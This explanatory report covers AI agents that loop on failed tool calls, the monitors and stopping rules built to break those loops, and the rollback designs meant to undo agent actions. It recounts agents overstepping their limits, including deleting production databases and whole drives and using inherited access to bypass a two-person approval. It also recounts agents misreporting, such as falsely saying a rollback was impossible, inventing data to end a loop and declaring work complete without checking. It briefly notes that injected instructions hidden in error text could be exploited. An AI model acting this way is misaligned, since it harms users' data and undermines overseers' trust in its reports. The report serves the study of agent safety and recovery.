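Seven of the eight models retried far too little when they were given only the error. Guidance fixed the problem in two models when it was in the tool's message, and in all of them when it came as a note. The 100% success with the note does not show that the models had diagnosed anything, because the note told them to retry.

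The low retry rates are also relevant to Gumaan's finding that the record of a failed call makes a repeat more likely. Woo and colleagues computed the same measure, corrective gain, on their own scenarios and found that it was positive on average, both for models of 3 to 35 billion parameters (+0.45 per token) and for larger ones (+0.52). In these models the record usually made a repeat less likely, which can be a drawback after a transient error, when a retry might succeed. The opposite effect, which Gumaan found, appeared in only about 12% of cases. The calculation was exploratory and the tasks were different, but it suggests that the copying effect stops dominating at a much smaller model size than Gumaan's fitted line implied.

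The note was riskier without guidance. Models still retried more after transient errors, but two also retried after unrecoverable errors, when they should have stopped. The rate of correct stopping after unrecoverable errors fell from 100% to 30% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 60% for Qwen3-8B. A note that reports a failure without classifying it can therefore start a loop.

#### Why some Llama models would not stop

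Removing the failed call caused a more serious problem in the Llama models. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95% of unrecoverable errors with the original error message, but after only 2% with C2, where the note replaces the failed call. Llama-3.1-8B rarely stopped even with the original message, and with C2 it never did. In 55 of 60 scenarios it kept calling the same tool until it reached the turn limit.

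Stronger wording had no effect on the 8B model, which stopped in 0 of 60 cases even with "Do not call any tool again" in the prompt. It stopped in 59 of 60 cases when a new user message followed the failed exchange, and in 58 of 60 when its history contained three of its own failed calls. C4, which opens a new user turn but removes the failed call, did not help the 8B model. The model apparently needed both the failed call and the new turn, which only C3 provides. With C3, the 8B model stopped in 98% of cases and the 70B model in 100%.

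Gumaan's advice to replace a failed call with a description may not suit every model. In the Llama models, a very similar change removed the text that made them stop, so harness developers would have to test Gumaan's change on the model they use.

Averaged over all models, C3 beat C2 by 3.9 points among the smaller models and 5.3 among the larger ones, but the difference disappears without the two Llama models. Qwen2.5-7B did slightly worse with C3. Woo and colleagues also inserted errors at 30 points in real coding sessions and tested one model from each group. C3 led to the right action in 55.6% and 57.8% of cases, 34.4 points more than the original error message for both models. In these sessions, C3 clearly beat C2 only with the larger model, and only when a response counted as right even if it included other calls.

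#### From the next action to the whole task

A better next action is useful only if it changes the task's outcome. Woo and colleagues built C3 into the software that runs the model and tested it on two benchmarks. The software had to recognise and classify errors itself, using flags and standard error texts.

On ToolMaze, which makes tools fail on purpose, the notes raised the pass rate on runs with visible errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for two models with 32 and 70 billion parameters. For the smaller models, nearly all the gain came from transient errors, where the pass rate rose from 2.7% to 28.3%. After a permanent error, a run passes if the model stops calling tools, even if it hasn't completed the task.

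The software gave the right guidance for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's errors. It gave no guidance for 66.3% and the wrong guidance for 3.9%, where it misclassified permanent errors as temporary. A test program given the exact type of every error scored 16.8 and 18.5 points higher than the software, so better classification would probably help.

On the second benchmark, Loud/Quiet, the notes made no measurable difference (−1.1 and +0.5 points). The program with exact knowledge of the errors did no better, so poor classification can't be the whole explanation. Loud/Quiet compares the state at the end of a multi-turn task with the correct state, and agreement was already about 80% and 77% without notes. Woo and colleagues suggest that correcting a single step may not be enough to change the final state. The ToolMaze gains are therefore good evidence that notes improve an agent's response to an error,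 but weaker evidence that they help it finish long tasks.

In a small test with a real coding agent, a data service refused access because a token was missing. With the notes, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs and made one request in each. Without them, Qwen3-8B averaged 7.7 requests a run and Qwen3-32B 3.8, and between a third and a half of the runs left a result file with invented data. The test had only six tasks, so the exact percentages mean little, but the invented files show that an agent can end a loop by making up data, which is worse than stopping.

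The notes take little compute to process, but advice to retry a payment can lead to a duplicate charge. Woo and colleagues tested only read-only and benchmark tools. They advise giving retry guidance only when the call is read-only, idempotent or protected against duplicates by the system that executes it. C3 also moves the tool's error text into a user turn, which models treat as more authoritative than tool output, so an attacker could exploit it by hiding instructions in an error message.

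### Monitors that diagnose and redirect

Some agents keep repeating a call that succeeds, such as reading the same unchanged file, so a note about a failed call can't help them. Recognising that kind of loop requires looking at several steps of the trajectory. Wink, the system that Nanda and colleagues built for coding agents at Meta, has a second model read the trajectory at fixed intervals, every five steps in one of their tests. If the second model detects a loop, a departure from the instructions or repeated tool failures, the harness adds a hidden message telling the agent what to do differently. The agent keeps working while the second model reads, so the advice can arrive several steps late, and in some cases the agent had already recovered by then.

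Nanda and colleagues' classifier found loops in 5.2% of about 43,000 trajectories, making them one of the rarer problems. Tool call failures appeared in 14%. Loops were more common with Claude Opus 4.5 (3.6%) than with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2.2%), although Opus followed instructions better.

Nanda and colleagues report that 90% of agents recovered after a single nudge. Among those with reasoning problems, a category that consists of loops, the rate was 94%. These rates overstate recovery because they cover only trajectories that received exactly one nudge. An agent that failed to recover would often have received another and been counted in a different group. In that group, 74% recovered from loops, which brings the combined rate to about 80%. There is no comparison with agents that received no nudge, and a language model judged the recoveries.

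Their 15-day trial is better evidence. They turned Wink on for a random half of the traffic, and engineers had to intervene 4.2% less often per session. Token use fell by 5.3%, and the share of failed tool calls fell from 5.29% to 5.07%. These effects are real but small, partly because most sessions never needed a nudge. In a sample of the failures, the most common reason was that the agent ignored the advice (37%). A nudge is more text in the context, so it can fail in the same way as a user's correction.

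#### Learning which advice works

Sentry, the system by Ji and colleagues, also watches the agent from outside, but it keeps a record of advice that worked. It treats two kinds of failure differently:

1. If the agent writes an action that the environment cannot execute, Sentry shows it the required format and asks for a corrected action.
2. If the agent seems to be looping, stalled or reasoning without evidence, Sentry looks at its last five steps and names the failure. It then retrieves up to five lessons from similar failures and uses them to write advice for the next step.
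3. After such advice, Sentry checks over the next ten steps whether the agent has recovered. Only then does it store a new lesson. It never uses the task's score for this check.

The main tests used Qwen3.5-9B as both the agent and the monitor. Ji and colleagues also ran their own implementation of Wink's method with the same model.

| Test | Agent alone | Wink's method | Sentry |
|---|---|---|---|
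| WebShop, online shopping (reward from 0 to 1) | 0.170 | 0.264 | 0.468 |
| AppWorld, everyday apps (checks passed) | 25.6% | 27.6% | 38.5% |
| SWE-bench Lite, software issues (solved) | 20% | 18% | 30% |
| Mind2Web Replay, web tasks (steps completed) | 42% | 37% | 74% |

The gains are large, but SWE-bench Lite had only 50 tasks, so a 30% solve rate means five more issues than the agent solved alone. Some of the improvement comes from correcting badly formatted actions rather than breaking loops. Without those corrections, the WebShop reward fell from 0.468 to 0.297. Sentry also resolved 92.6% of invalid actions but only 64% of stalls, and just 34% of stalls on SWE-bench Lite.

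The 200 paired runs isolate the effect of Sentry's advice because both copies of the agent started from the same point. With the advice, 60.5% of agents recovered, compared with 33.5% without it. The advised copy ended with a higher score in 74 pairs, a lower score in 25 and the same score in 101, so the advice helped about three times as often as it hurt.

Advice does the most harm when the agent doesn't need it. When Ji and colleagues removed the check on whether the agent needed help, the WebShop reward fell to 0.136, below that of the agent with no monitor. In a test on new tasks, keeping the full list of lessons visible from the start also lowered the reward, from 0.364 to 0.296, even though the agent still received the relevant lessons at the right moment. In one run with another system's recovery rules in its context, an agent found a suitable product but kept comparing alternatives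 and never bought it. Advice such as "broaden the search if nothing turns up" helps a stuck agent but can mislead one that has already found what it needs.

Sentry used 1.54 times as many tokens as the unaided agent. It added 46 seconds per task on Mind2Web Replay but saved about 32 seconds on SWE-bench Lite, probably because it cut loops short. The results also held with a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, but neither study shows how much a monitor would help the strongest current agents.

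### When another repair attempt does harm

Some loops look like progress. A coding agent runs a test, edits the code, runs the test again and edits again, and each edit is different. If the edits sometimes break code that was right, further attempts can make the result worse. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, derive a rule for ending such a loop, called VRR-Stop. It uses three probabilities:

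- *b* is the probability that the current version is right.
- *α* (alpha) is the probability that a repair fixes a wrong version.
- *β* (beta) is the probability that a repair breaks a right one.

The expected change in the probability of a right result from one more repair is

G = (1 − b)α − bβ

The agent should repair again only if G is above zero, or above a small minimum that makes the attempt worthwhile. G is zero when b equals α / (α + β), so if b is higher than that, another repair is expected to do harm.

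Wu and colleagues measured α and β for Qwen2.5-3B on school mathematics problems. In a favourable setting, α was 0.423 and β was 0.020, which puts the threshold at about 0.95. In a stress test, the repairing model received a corrupted copy of the problem. Its α was 0.320 and its β was 0.786, so the threshold was only 0.29. The formula gives these expected changes:

| Probability that the current version is right | Favourable setting | Stress test |
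|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | +0.33 | +0.10 |
| 0.50 | +0.20 | −0.23 |
| 0.70 | +0.11 | −0.45 |
| 0.97 | −0.01 | −0.75 |

At a confidence of 0.70, for example, the stress test gives 0.30 × 0.320 − 0.70 × 0.786 = −0.454. The same confidence is a reason to continue in one setting and to stop in the other, so no fixed number of attempts suits both.

The formula also covers the simple loop on record 2093. An update with version 7 can never succeed, so α is 0, G cannot be positive, and the agent should stop. In practice, the formula is hard to apply because the harness isn't given the value of α.

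The agent isn't told b either, so Wu and colleagues estimate it by asking a verifying model eight times whether the current version is right, then applying Bayes' rule with the verifier's known error rates. In the stress test, where 70% of first answers were right, five approvals out of eight put b at 0.75, and the agent stops. Four approvals put it at 0.27, just below the threshold, and the agent tries another repair. One vote makes that much difference because the calculation treats the eight votes as independent. Votes from the same model on the same answer probably aren't, so the estimate likely overstates how certain the agent should be.

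In the stress test, always making five repairs reduced the share of right answers from 70.0% with no repairs to 11.6%. VRR-Stop reached 72.2%, a gain of 2.2 points over making no repairs, which could be chance. The paper emphasises VRR-Stop's 60.6-point lead over five forced repairs, which mostly shows how bad the forced repairs were. In the favourable setting, VRR-Stop's caution left it at 84.5%, compared with 87.5% for always making five repairs.

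The rule fails when the verifier can hardly tell correct answers from wrong ones. With Llama-3-8B as the verifier, VRR-Stop kept repairing because its estimates were so far off, and the share of correct answers fell from 80.3% to 22.3%. For such cases, Wu and colleagues propose a simpler safeguard that keeps the old version unless a new one gets at least five more of the eight votes. With this safeguard, the share stayed at 79.3%. A harness can use it only if it has saved the old version.

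### Handing control to the user

A user may know things that no monitor can work out from the trajectory, such as whether the import has changed the record. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people working with a web agent on 20 tasks each. People sometimes stepped in because the agent kept repeating invalid or redundant actions, and they typically broke the loop by taking a few steps themselves.

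The participants differed in how often they stepped in and what they did next. Guo and colleagues measured the *handback rate*, the share of interventions after which the agent took at least one more step, and found four groups. "Collaborative" users stepped in early and briefly and nearly always handed back control. "Hands-on" users intervened often and handed back control some of the time. "Takeover" users stepped in late and tended to finish the task themselves. "Hands-off" users rarely intervened. A loop is likely to last longest with a hands-off user, so a harness can't rely on people to notice every loop.

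An agent could ask for help without waiting for the user to notice the loop. Guo and colleagues trained models to predict when a user was about to intervene, and people rated web agents with this ability 36.8% more useful. The training left out hands-off users, who may most need the agent to ask. Asking too often also makes an agent less useful, because each needless request interrupts the user.

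*Get an agent back on track*, a guide for users of Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor, advises first checking whether the agent is stuck, because it may be waiting for an approval or for a command that is still running. If the agent is doing something safe but wrong, the user can steer it with a message, which takes effect after the current tool call. If the next action could be destructive, the guide advises the user to stop the agent immediately.

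What the user writes next matters. The guide warns against "try again" and "fix it", since neither tells the agent what to change. For an agent that keeps repeating a failed action, it suggests a message with these instructions:

- Do not rerun the unchanged command.
- Summarise the first error and identify which assumption it disproves.
- Propose two different ways to recover.
- Do not edit files or run commands until the user has chosen one.

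In the import run, the second instruction would point the agent to its mistake, because the error disproves the assumption that the record was still at version 7. The last instruction keeps the agent from trying a new action that is worse than the loop. The guide reports no tests of this wording. Sending a message at all has some indirect support, since a new user turn after the failure made Llama-3.1-8B stop. But Gumaan's small models hardly responded to an instruction not to repeat a call, so the user should also check the agent's next action.

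If the agent still repeats itself, the user can change its context. Visual Studio Code can condense the conversation, and the user can specify what to keep and drop, for example keeping the cause of the failure and dropping repeated output. A new chat starts without the history, so the user has to restate the decisions and limits that still apply. Neither step changes any files, so the agent's earlier edits remain until someone reverses them.

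Handing control back to the agent can restart the loop if the agent's context is out of date. Suppose the user gives up on the agent and enters Maria Lindt's phone number by hand, which raises the record to version 9. The agent's context still contains version 7 from when it read the record and version 8 from the error messages. If the user then asks it to correct her postcode, it may well send version 8 and get another error, unless the user or the harness makes it read the record again first.

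## Why can an agent's actions so often not be undone?

After an agent stops, someone still has to find out what it changed and whether a copy of the earlier state exists. In the invented support case, there was no copy. Outcomes have varied more in real incidents, and in one the owner recovered data that the agent had said was destroyed.

### What 695 incidents can and cannot show

Wang and colleagues drew their incidents from two public collections of reported AI failures, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They searched for 98 agent products by name, for the collections' "agentic" tag, and for "agent" or "bot" in the titles. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They checked each against its press reports and excluded 255 in which the system was not an agent, did no actual harm, or failed in a way that didn't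 involve the people using or encountering it.

They then sorted the remaining 695 into 12 kinds of failure, which they developed from the incidents themselves over more than sixteen rounds of revision. Two of the twelve concern recovery, and each has 42 incidents:

- *No effective repair* means that the people affected cannot undo the action, correct the outcome or get a meaningful remedy.
- *Intervention or handoff failure* means that someone recognises the problem and tries to stop the system or take over, but does not regain control.

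An incident can count under both, so the two figures do not add up to 84. When an attempt to stop an agent fails, there is also more to repair. At an Australian telecoms company, a bot that managed incidents kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it. Stopping it later did not recall the technicians already on their way.

Wang and colleagues count 42 of 695 agent failures (6%) as beyond repair, but they warn that their counts describe the public record, not how common each failure is in use. The record over-represents severe outcomes and rarely includes failures that a company catches internally. If an agent deletes a folder and the user restores it from a backup five minutes later, a newspaper is unlikely to report it.

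The search also missed cases. The researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records it had not picked up and found that 23 belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, roughly a quarter of all that qualify.

Only some of the 42 cases involve an agent's action that nobody could reverse. In 22, a person was involved at each step, and what needed repair was usually a statement, such as Microsoft Copilot's false claims about a German journalist. In the other 20, the system worked more independently. Neither collection records whether anyone could undo the outcome, so the researchers had to judge this from press reports, which may have been published before a recovery.

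### Two databases that came back

The four cases below are among the best known, and in two of them the owners got their data back.

| Case | What undo needed | When that was lost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | An earlier version of the database | Never | The user restored the data |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A backup that the agent's token could not delete | PocketOS lost its recent backups in the same call as the data, but its provider kept another copy | The provider restored the data |
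| Gemini CLI, July 2025 | A copy of each file from before the next one overwrote it | From the second file onwards | All but one file lost |
| Antigravity, late 2025 | A copy on another drive, or deletion through the recycle bin | When the command ran | Recovery largely failed |

In the Replit case, the agent deleted a production database belonging to SaaStr founder Jason Lemkin. It then told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried one anyway. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote, in a post quoted in ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse into why developers are still wary of AI coding assistants*. According to a description of the feature quoted by The Stack, a rollback also covers "any database changes".

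The deletion could therefore have been undone all along, and the agent's statement about it was false. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin suspected the agent had either made the answer up or lacked information about its recovery options. No published source establishes which explanation is right. The second is plausible, since a model has information about a platform's recovery features only from its training or its context. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have rebuilt the database by hand instead of restoring it.

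PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post by its founder (Crane), describes how a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database and all its volume-level backups. The agent did this with one call to Railway, the company's hosting provider, and the deletion took nine seconds.

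The agent was working on a routine task in a test environment when it found a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a *volume*, a unit of storage, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*. The Verge warns that some of the details come from the agent's own account.

*9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (gu-log, 2026) prints the command, which contains the volume's identifier and a token, a string that proves the sender has permission. Railway did not ask for confirmation. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, and Crane said the company would never have stored it if it had known the token could also delete production volumes. Railway kept the volume's backups inside the volume itself, and a line in its documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups. PocketOS's most recent other backup was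 three months old.

Railway later restored the data from off-site disaster backups, as Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups* reports, so only the provider could undo the deletion. Wang and colleagues use the deleted backups as an example of an action that removes what its reversal depends on, but they don't mention the recovery. Their example is accurate for the backups PocketOS controlled, but a reader of their paper could easily conclude that the data was permanently lost.

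### Two sets of files that did not

Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's agent for the command line. He asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents into a new subfolder. The sequence of errors comes from Gupta's own analysis, as retold in the AI Incident Database's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) and by Vanlightly, in *Remediation*:

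1. The agent ran a command to create the new folder. The command failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked.
2. It moved the files to the new folder one at a time. When the destination doesn't exist, the Windows move command renames the file instead. Every file therefore got the same new name, and each one overwrote the last.
3. It listed the original folder, found no files there and declared this stage complete.
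4. Gupta asked it to reverse the operation, and it tried to recover the files from a folder that had never existed.

With three files called A, B and C, the first move can be undone by renaming A back. The second move overwrites A with B, and the third overwrites B with C. A copy of each file, made before the next move, would have been enough to undo all this.

The agent's last message appears in a discussion of *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, which Gupta posted as anuraag2601. The agent reported that the files had gone to "an unknown location" and that its security settings kept it from searching outside the project folder, which was now empty. If the folder really was empty, the one surviving file was somewhere the agent could not look. Restricting an agent to one folder limits the damage it can do elsewhere, but can also hinder repairs.

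A user known publicly as Tassos M. was building a program to sort photos with Antigravity, a Google coding tool released in November 2025. The agent tried to clear the project's cache, a folder of temporary files, by running `rmdir /s /q d:\`. The `/s` option deletes a folder with everything in it, `/q` skips the request for confirmation, and `d:\` is the whole drive. One report in the AI Incident Database attributes the wrong path to a parsing error. Notebookcheck reports that only the current project folder survived.

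In a message quoted by Fudzilla, the agent blamed the `/q` option for bypassing the recycle bin. This is wrong, because `rmdir` bypasses the recycle bin with or without `/q`. The user could have restored the files if the agent had used a tool that moves them to the bin, or if he had kept a copy on another drive. Without either, he was left with whatever recovery software could find once the command had run.

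Two similar reports come directly from users. *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive* describes a Cursor agent that was running commands without approval and tried to remove one empty folder. An error in the quotation marks changed the path to the root of the drive, and the command deleted about 200 GB. In a July 2026 post on Google's developer forum titled *CRITICAL BUG*, a user reports that Antigravity deleted their personal folders through another malformed `rmdir`. These accounts are unverified and don't show how often such deletions happen, but all three involve the same command and options.

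### Why a reverse command is often not enough

People often think of undo as running an action backwards. For that to work, there has to be a second operation that always restores the earlier state. If *f* is the agent's action and *s* the state before it, the reverse operation *g* must satisfy

g(f(s)) = s, for every state *s* in which the agent might act

Overwriting a value breaks this condition. Suppose record 2081 holds either 111 or 222, and the agent writes 333. The record then holds 333 in both cases. Since *g* starts from the same record each time, it cannot return 111 in one case and 222 in the other.

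Saving the old value before the edit solves the problem. The system then holds both 333 and the old value, so *g* only has to write the old value back.

The condition also explains the Gemini case. Moving a file is reversible unless it replaces a file that already has the new name. The agent used the same command each time, but only the first move could be reversed. A developer therefore can't simply divide tools into reversible and irreversible ones, because whether a call can be reversed may depend on the state of the system when it arrives.

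Undoing an agent's actions is harder when the agent has a shell, which accepts any command the operating system supports. If a customer database offers twenty ways to change a record, its developer can write a reverse operation for each, but nobody can do that for every possible shell command. The protection has to come from the file system or saved copies, which don't depend on what the command was.

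### Backups within the agent's reach

A backup helps only against events that leave it intact. The PocketOS backups would have helped if the agent had written bad data into the database, but they didn't protect against deletion of the volume, because that deleted the backups too.

The token mattered as much as the location. Many systems rely on people not using all the access they have, but an agent that finds or inherits that access may use it. Wang and colleagues describe a case from December 2025 in which Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug, which let it bypass the two-person approval normally required for production changes. Kiro decided to delete and recreate an environment, and an AWS service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours.

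They conclude that reversibility depends on what the agent is permitted to do, and that nobody can add it to the interface afterwards. They are right about the timing, since in all four cases the outcome depended on copies made before the agent's mistake. But the agent's permissions are only part of the explanation. Railway's off-site backups saved the data, even though the agent had permission to make a destructive call, because that call could not reach them.

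### Effects that have left the system

Some effects remain even if every file and record is restored. Vanlightly's example is an email sent to the wrong person, who can't unread it. In another incident in Wang and colleagues' collection, a financial firm's agent responded to a deceptive request by exporting 45,000 customer records. The firm still had its own copy, so it had nothing to restore, but it could not take back the exported one.

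Other people may also have acted on the change. Suppose the wrong phone number stays in the Bern record for a week, and the company texts Maria Lindt's appointment details to it. Restoring the old number fixes the record, but a stranger has already read the message. The longer a mistake goes unnoticed, the more of its effects are likely to be outside the system. Lovable, a tool that builds apps, generated a login check with its logic reversed, and more than 170 apps went live with the flaw before anyone caught it. One of them exposed 18,697 user records. Correcting the code fixes the login check, but it can't undo the exposure of those records.

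An agent's tools are also usually designed for the person giving the instructions. In the waitlist case, the member who lost the place had no undo button. The agent failed to restore the place, but the gym's staff might have been able to.

### Agents that are wrong about what they left behind

To repair something, an agent needs an accurate picture of the current state. Vanlightly says that the Gemini agent's picture had drifted from reality, so it destroyed the files and then looked for them in the wrong place. The Replit agent made the opposite mistake and believed that recoverable data had been destroyed. An agent's statement that it has restored something, or that restoring it is impossible, therefore needs checking.

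The check can take very little work, but it has to give a different result when the action has failed. Gupta notes that Gemini never confirmed that its command to create the folder had worked. It could have found out with one call, by listing the parent folder before it moved any files. It did look at the original folder after the moves, but that folder would have been empty whether or not the files had arrived safely.

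Vanlightly would not want such an agent to attempt a repair, in case it did more damage. That is sensible after a deletion on a disk, because new files can overwrite data that recovery software might still find, but it is too strict as a general rule. An agent can restore a saved phone number and reread the record to check it as well as a person can, with little risk. His stronger point is that recovery should not depend on the agent's understanding of what happened. A person or a separate program can restore a backup without asking the agent.

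### Who pays for an undo

Why were copies and simple checks missing if they would have prevented so much loss? There is some evidence about users and about records of incidents, but the explanation for developers is mostly inference.

Wang and colleagues point out that agent safety benchmarks score the model's behaviour while keeping the user's role fixed, so the tests do not vary the user's ability to stop the agent or undo the result. They propose keeping the model and task the same, changing the deployment, and asking what the user could have seen, stopped and undone. The incident collections also omit most of this information, including how many actions the agent took after the last human input and who bore the harm. A company choosing an agent therefore has little information about how recoverable each product's mistakes are.

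Ordinary capability benchmarks probably weaken the incentive further. Every run must start from the same state for results to be comparable, so the tester can always restore the environment. A deleted database then counts the same as any other failed task. Suppose two agents each complete 95 of 100 tasks, and in the five failures one leaves the database untouched while the other wipes it. If the benchmark scores only completion, both get 95%.

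Some benchmarks work differently. Loud/Quiet, for example, scores the final state, so it can detect some damage. But with this kind of scoring, an agent gets no credit for saving a copy that it turns out not to need. An agent that overwrites values without recording the old ones can get full marks as long as it makes no mistakes during the test.

Building undo also costs money every time an agent acts, while the benefit comes only after a mistake. If undo costs *c* per action, a fraction *p* of actions need it, and each successful undo avoids a loss *L*, it is worth having when

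c < p × L

Suppose one action in 10,000 needs reversing. Being able to undo actions is then worth up to 2 cents per action if the average loss is $200, and up to $5 if it is $50,000. These figures are invented, but the difference between them may explain why a developer might protect whole databases and leave single fields unprotected. This calculation assumes that whoever pays for the undo feature also bears the loss. In practice, the tool's developer usually pays for the feature, while the customer loses the data.

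Saving old values takes storage, and it also requires the developer to decide how long to keep them, who may read them, and what an undo should do if somebody has edited the record since. Keeping everything can also defeat the purpose of a deletion. A user who deletes 200 GB to make room frees no space until the saved copy is deleted too, and a customer who asks a company to erase their data does not want it kept in an undo log.

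Users also have reasons to accept the risk. Claude Code lets them require approval before certain actions, but some programmers prefer to let the agent decide more by itself, partly because it saves time, according to Fortune (2026). They notice the time saved every day, and most users will never lose a drive. An approval request cannot restore lost data, but it gives the user a chance to notice that a command targets a whole drive. Wang and colleagues warn that people can start approving requests without reading them, which would make approval less effective.

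A public failure can change these calculations quickly. After Lemkin's posts, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company had worked over the weekend and begun to separate development databases from production ones automatically. It also improved its rollback systems and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. The speed suggests that the separation, at least, had been missing because it was not a priority rather than because it was technically difficult. It is weaker evidence of how much work it would take to add undo to every tool an agent might use, because keeping an agent away from production data prevents one kind of mistake without making the others reversible.

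## How can a system roll back what an agent did?

Few agent systems have a way to reverse their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Those 27 include systems that can only correct their own stored memories, and mechanisms that undo a payment or a deletion are even rarer. Most of the methods come from databases and are much older than AI agents.

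### A trip with one wrong email

In another invented example, an agent arranges a business trip. It books a flight, charges $400 to the company card, emails the itinerary to Tom Berger, and adds the trip to a shared calendar. Every tool returns "ok", but the address book contains two Tom Bergers, and the agent emailed the one who works for a supplier instead of the user's colleague. The user notices an hour later, after somebody else has added a meeting to the same calendar.

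Only the email was wrong, so the ideal repair would leave the other three steps alone. The table shows what four rollback mechanisms could do about each step if the user decided to cancel the whole trip instead. The entries for staging apply if the user spots the wrong address before approving anything.

| Step | Snapshot of the company's systems | Log of inverse operations | Compensating actions | Staging |
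|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | Still booked | Still booked | Cancelled, perhaps for a fee | Never booked |
| Card | Still charged | Still charged | Refunded, with both entries on the statement | Never charged |
| Email | Still in the supplier's inbox | Still in the supplier's inbox | Followed by an apology | Never sent |
| Calendar | Trip removed, and the new meeting with it | Trip removed, meeting kept | Trip removed, meeting kept | Never changed |

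### Restoring a snapshot

A snapshot is a saved copy of a system's state. The harness copies the files, database or virtual machine before the agent starts, and restoring the snapshot overwrites the current state with that copy. This undoes a shell command as easily as a file edit, provided the snapshot includes everything the command changed.

The copy must be out of the agent's reach, unlike PocketOS's own backups. Copying everything before each step takes a lot of resources, so *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends saving only what has changed since the previous checkpoint.

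The snapshot doesn't cover the airline, the bank or the supplier's inbox. Restoring it would remove the trip from the calendar but leave the paid seat on the plane, which may be worse than doing nothing because the calendar would no longer remind anyone to cancel. It would also delete the new meeting, which was added after the snapshot.

### Replaying a log backwards

A log of inverse operations records how to reverse each change. For the calendar, it would contain "delete entry 88", and for an edited field it would contain the old value. To undo the agent's work, the system runs the logged operations in order from the last change to the first. The new meeting stays on the calendar because it isn't in the agent's log.

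The system has to restore old values in reverse order. If an agent changes a value from 1 to 2 and then from 2 to 3, the log contains the old values 1 and 2. Restoring 2 and then 1 returns the value to 1, while restoring them in the order they were logged would leave it at 2.

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes such a log for agents that fix failures in cloud systems. Each time the agent changes something, the system puts the action and the affected object's earlier state on top of a stack. An undo takes entries off the top until it gets back to the starting point. The system rejects any action that has no undo operation or replaces it with one that does, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

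The same rule would have blocked every email, both the wrong one and the correct ones, because no operation can unsend an email. The log can't exactly reverse the flight or the payment either, since the airline and the bank keep their own records.

### Running compensating actions in reverse

A compensating action offsets an earlier action without erasing it. The *saga pattern*, which *POLAR* (2026) traces to a 1987 database paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem, pairs each step of a long task with a compensating action. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order. SagaLLM, a system *POLAR* describes, prepares the compensating actions while building the workflow.

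For the trip, the sequence would be:

1. Delete the calendar entry.
2. Email the supplier's Tom Berger to apologize and ask him to delete the itinerary.
3. Refund the $400.
4. Cancel the flight.

To roll back a booking, the system must have saved the booking reference, the payment number, the address it used and the calendar entry's identifier. It also needs permission to cancel and refund. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* therefore requires every instruction with side effects to include its compensation (the action that undoes it), so that a policy allowing the booking also allows its cancellation.

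Compensation does not fully restore the earlier state. The airline may keep a fee, and Tom Berger has still read the itinerary. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that compensation can itself fail, and someone then has to sort out a half-cancelled trip by hand. A saga also starts compensating only when something reports a failure. The email tool returned "ok", so in this case a person would have to start the compensation.

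### Staging changes until approval

Staging avoids the need for an undo by delaying the change. The agent writes its actions to a waiting area, and a person or program then releases or discards them. The system has to save each pending action in full so that the reviewer can see details such as the actual address and amount. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and Liu, 2026) describes a system that checks the whole sequence of actions before it releases any external effect.

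Some actions can't be delayed because later steps need their results. The calendar entry needs a real flight number, and the fare may rise while the booking waits in a queue. *AstronOS* (2026) commits an agent's proposed results only after a check, but warns that external tools may already have acted by the time a result arrives. Discarding the result doesn't reverse those actions.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines staging with compensation. Its example is a holiday booking much like the one here. The agent reserves the flight, hotel and car immediately, because it needs the confirmations and can cancel the reservations later. Atomix holds the confirmation email in a queue, and the agent receives only a notice that it is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the reservations in reverse order and discards the email.

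The test used 500 runs per method in which the email should not have gone out, for instance because a tool had failed or timed out.

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and replaying | 200 |
| Atomix, with the email wrongly classified | 300 |
| Atomix | 0 |

The numbers are round because the test interrupted the task in five ways, 100 times each, and the saga failed in four of the five. The saga's 80% is not the chance of a wrong email in real use. The row for the wrong classification is the more useful warning, because a developer has to tell Atomix which tools have irreversible effects, and one mistake removes the protection. Two older methods also sent no wrong emails, but only after the researchers wrote extra code for the email tool.

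Atomix alone would not have stopped the email to the wrong Tom Berger, because it holds an email only until the rest of the task has succeeded, and every step did succeed. Mohammadi and colleagues leave checks of what an action means to an optional step, which could be a person reading the address.

### When the success message gets lost

Suppose the bank charges the card but its reply never arrives, so the agent sees only a timeout. If the agent retries without checking whether the charge went through, the company could pay $800 for a $400 flight. Similarly, repeating a request to create a customer record could produce duplicate records.

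An *idempotency key* prevents this by giving the request an identity:

1. Before the first attempt, the harness creates a key, such as "trip-51-fare", and saves it.
2. It sends the key with the payment request.
3. The payment service charges the card and stores the key with the amount and the result, all in a single step that either completes or has no effect.
4. If a request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result and doesn't charge again.

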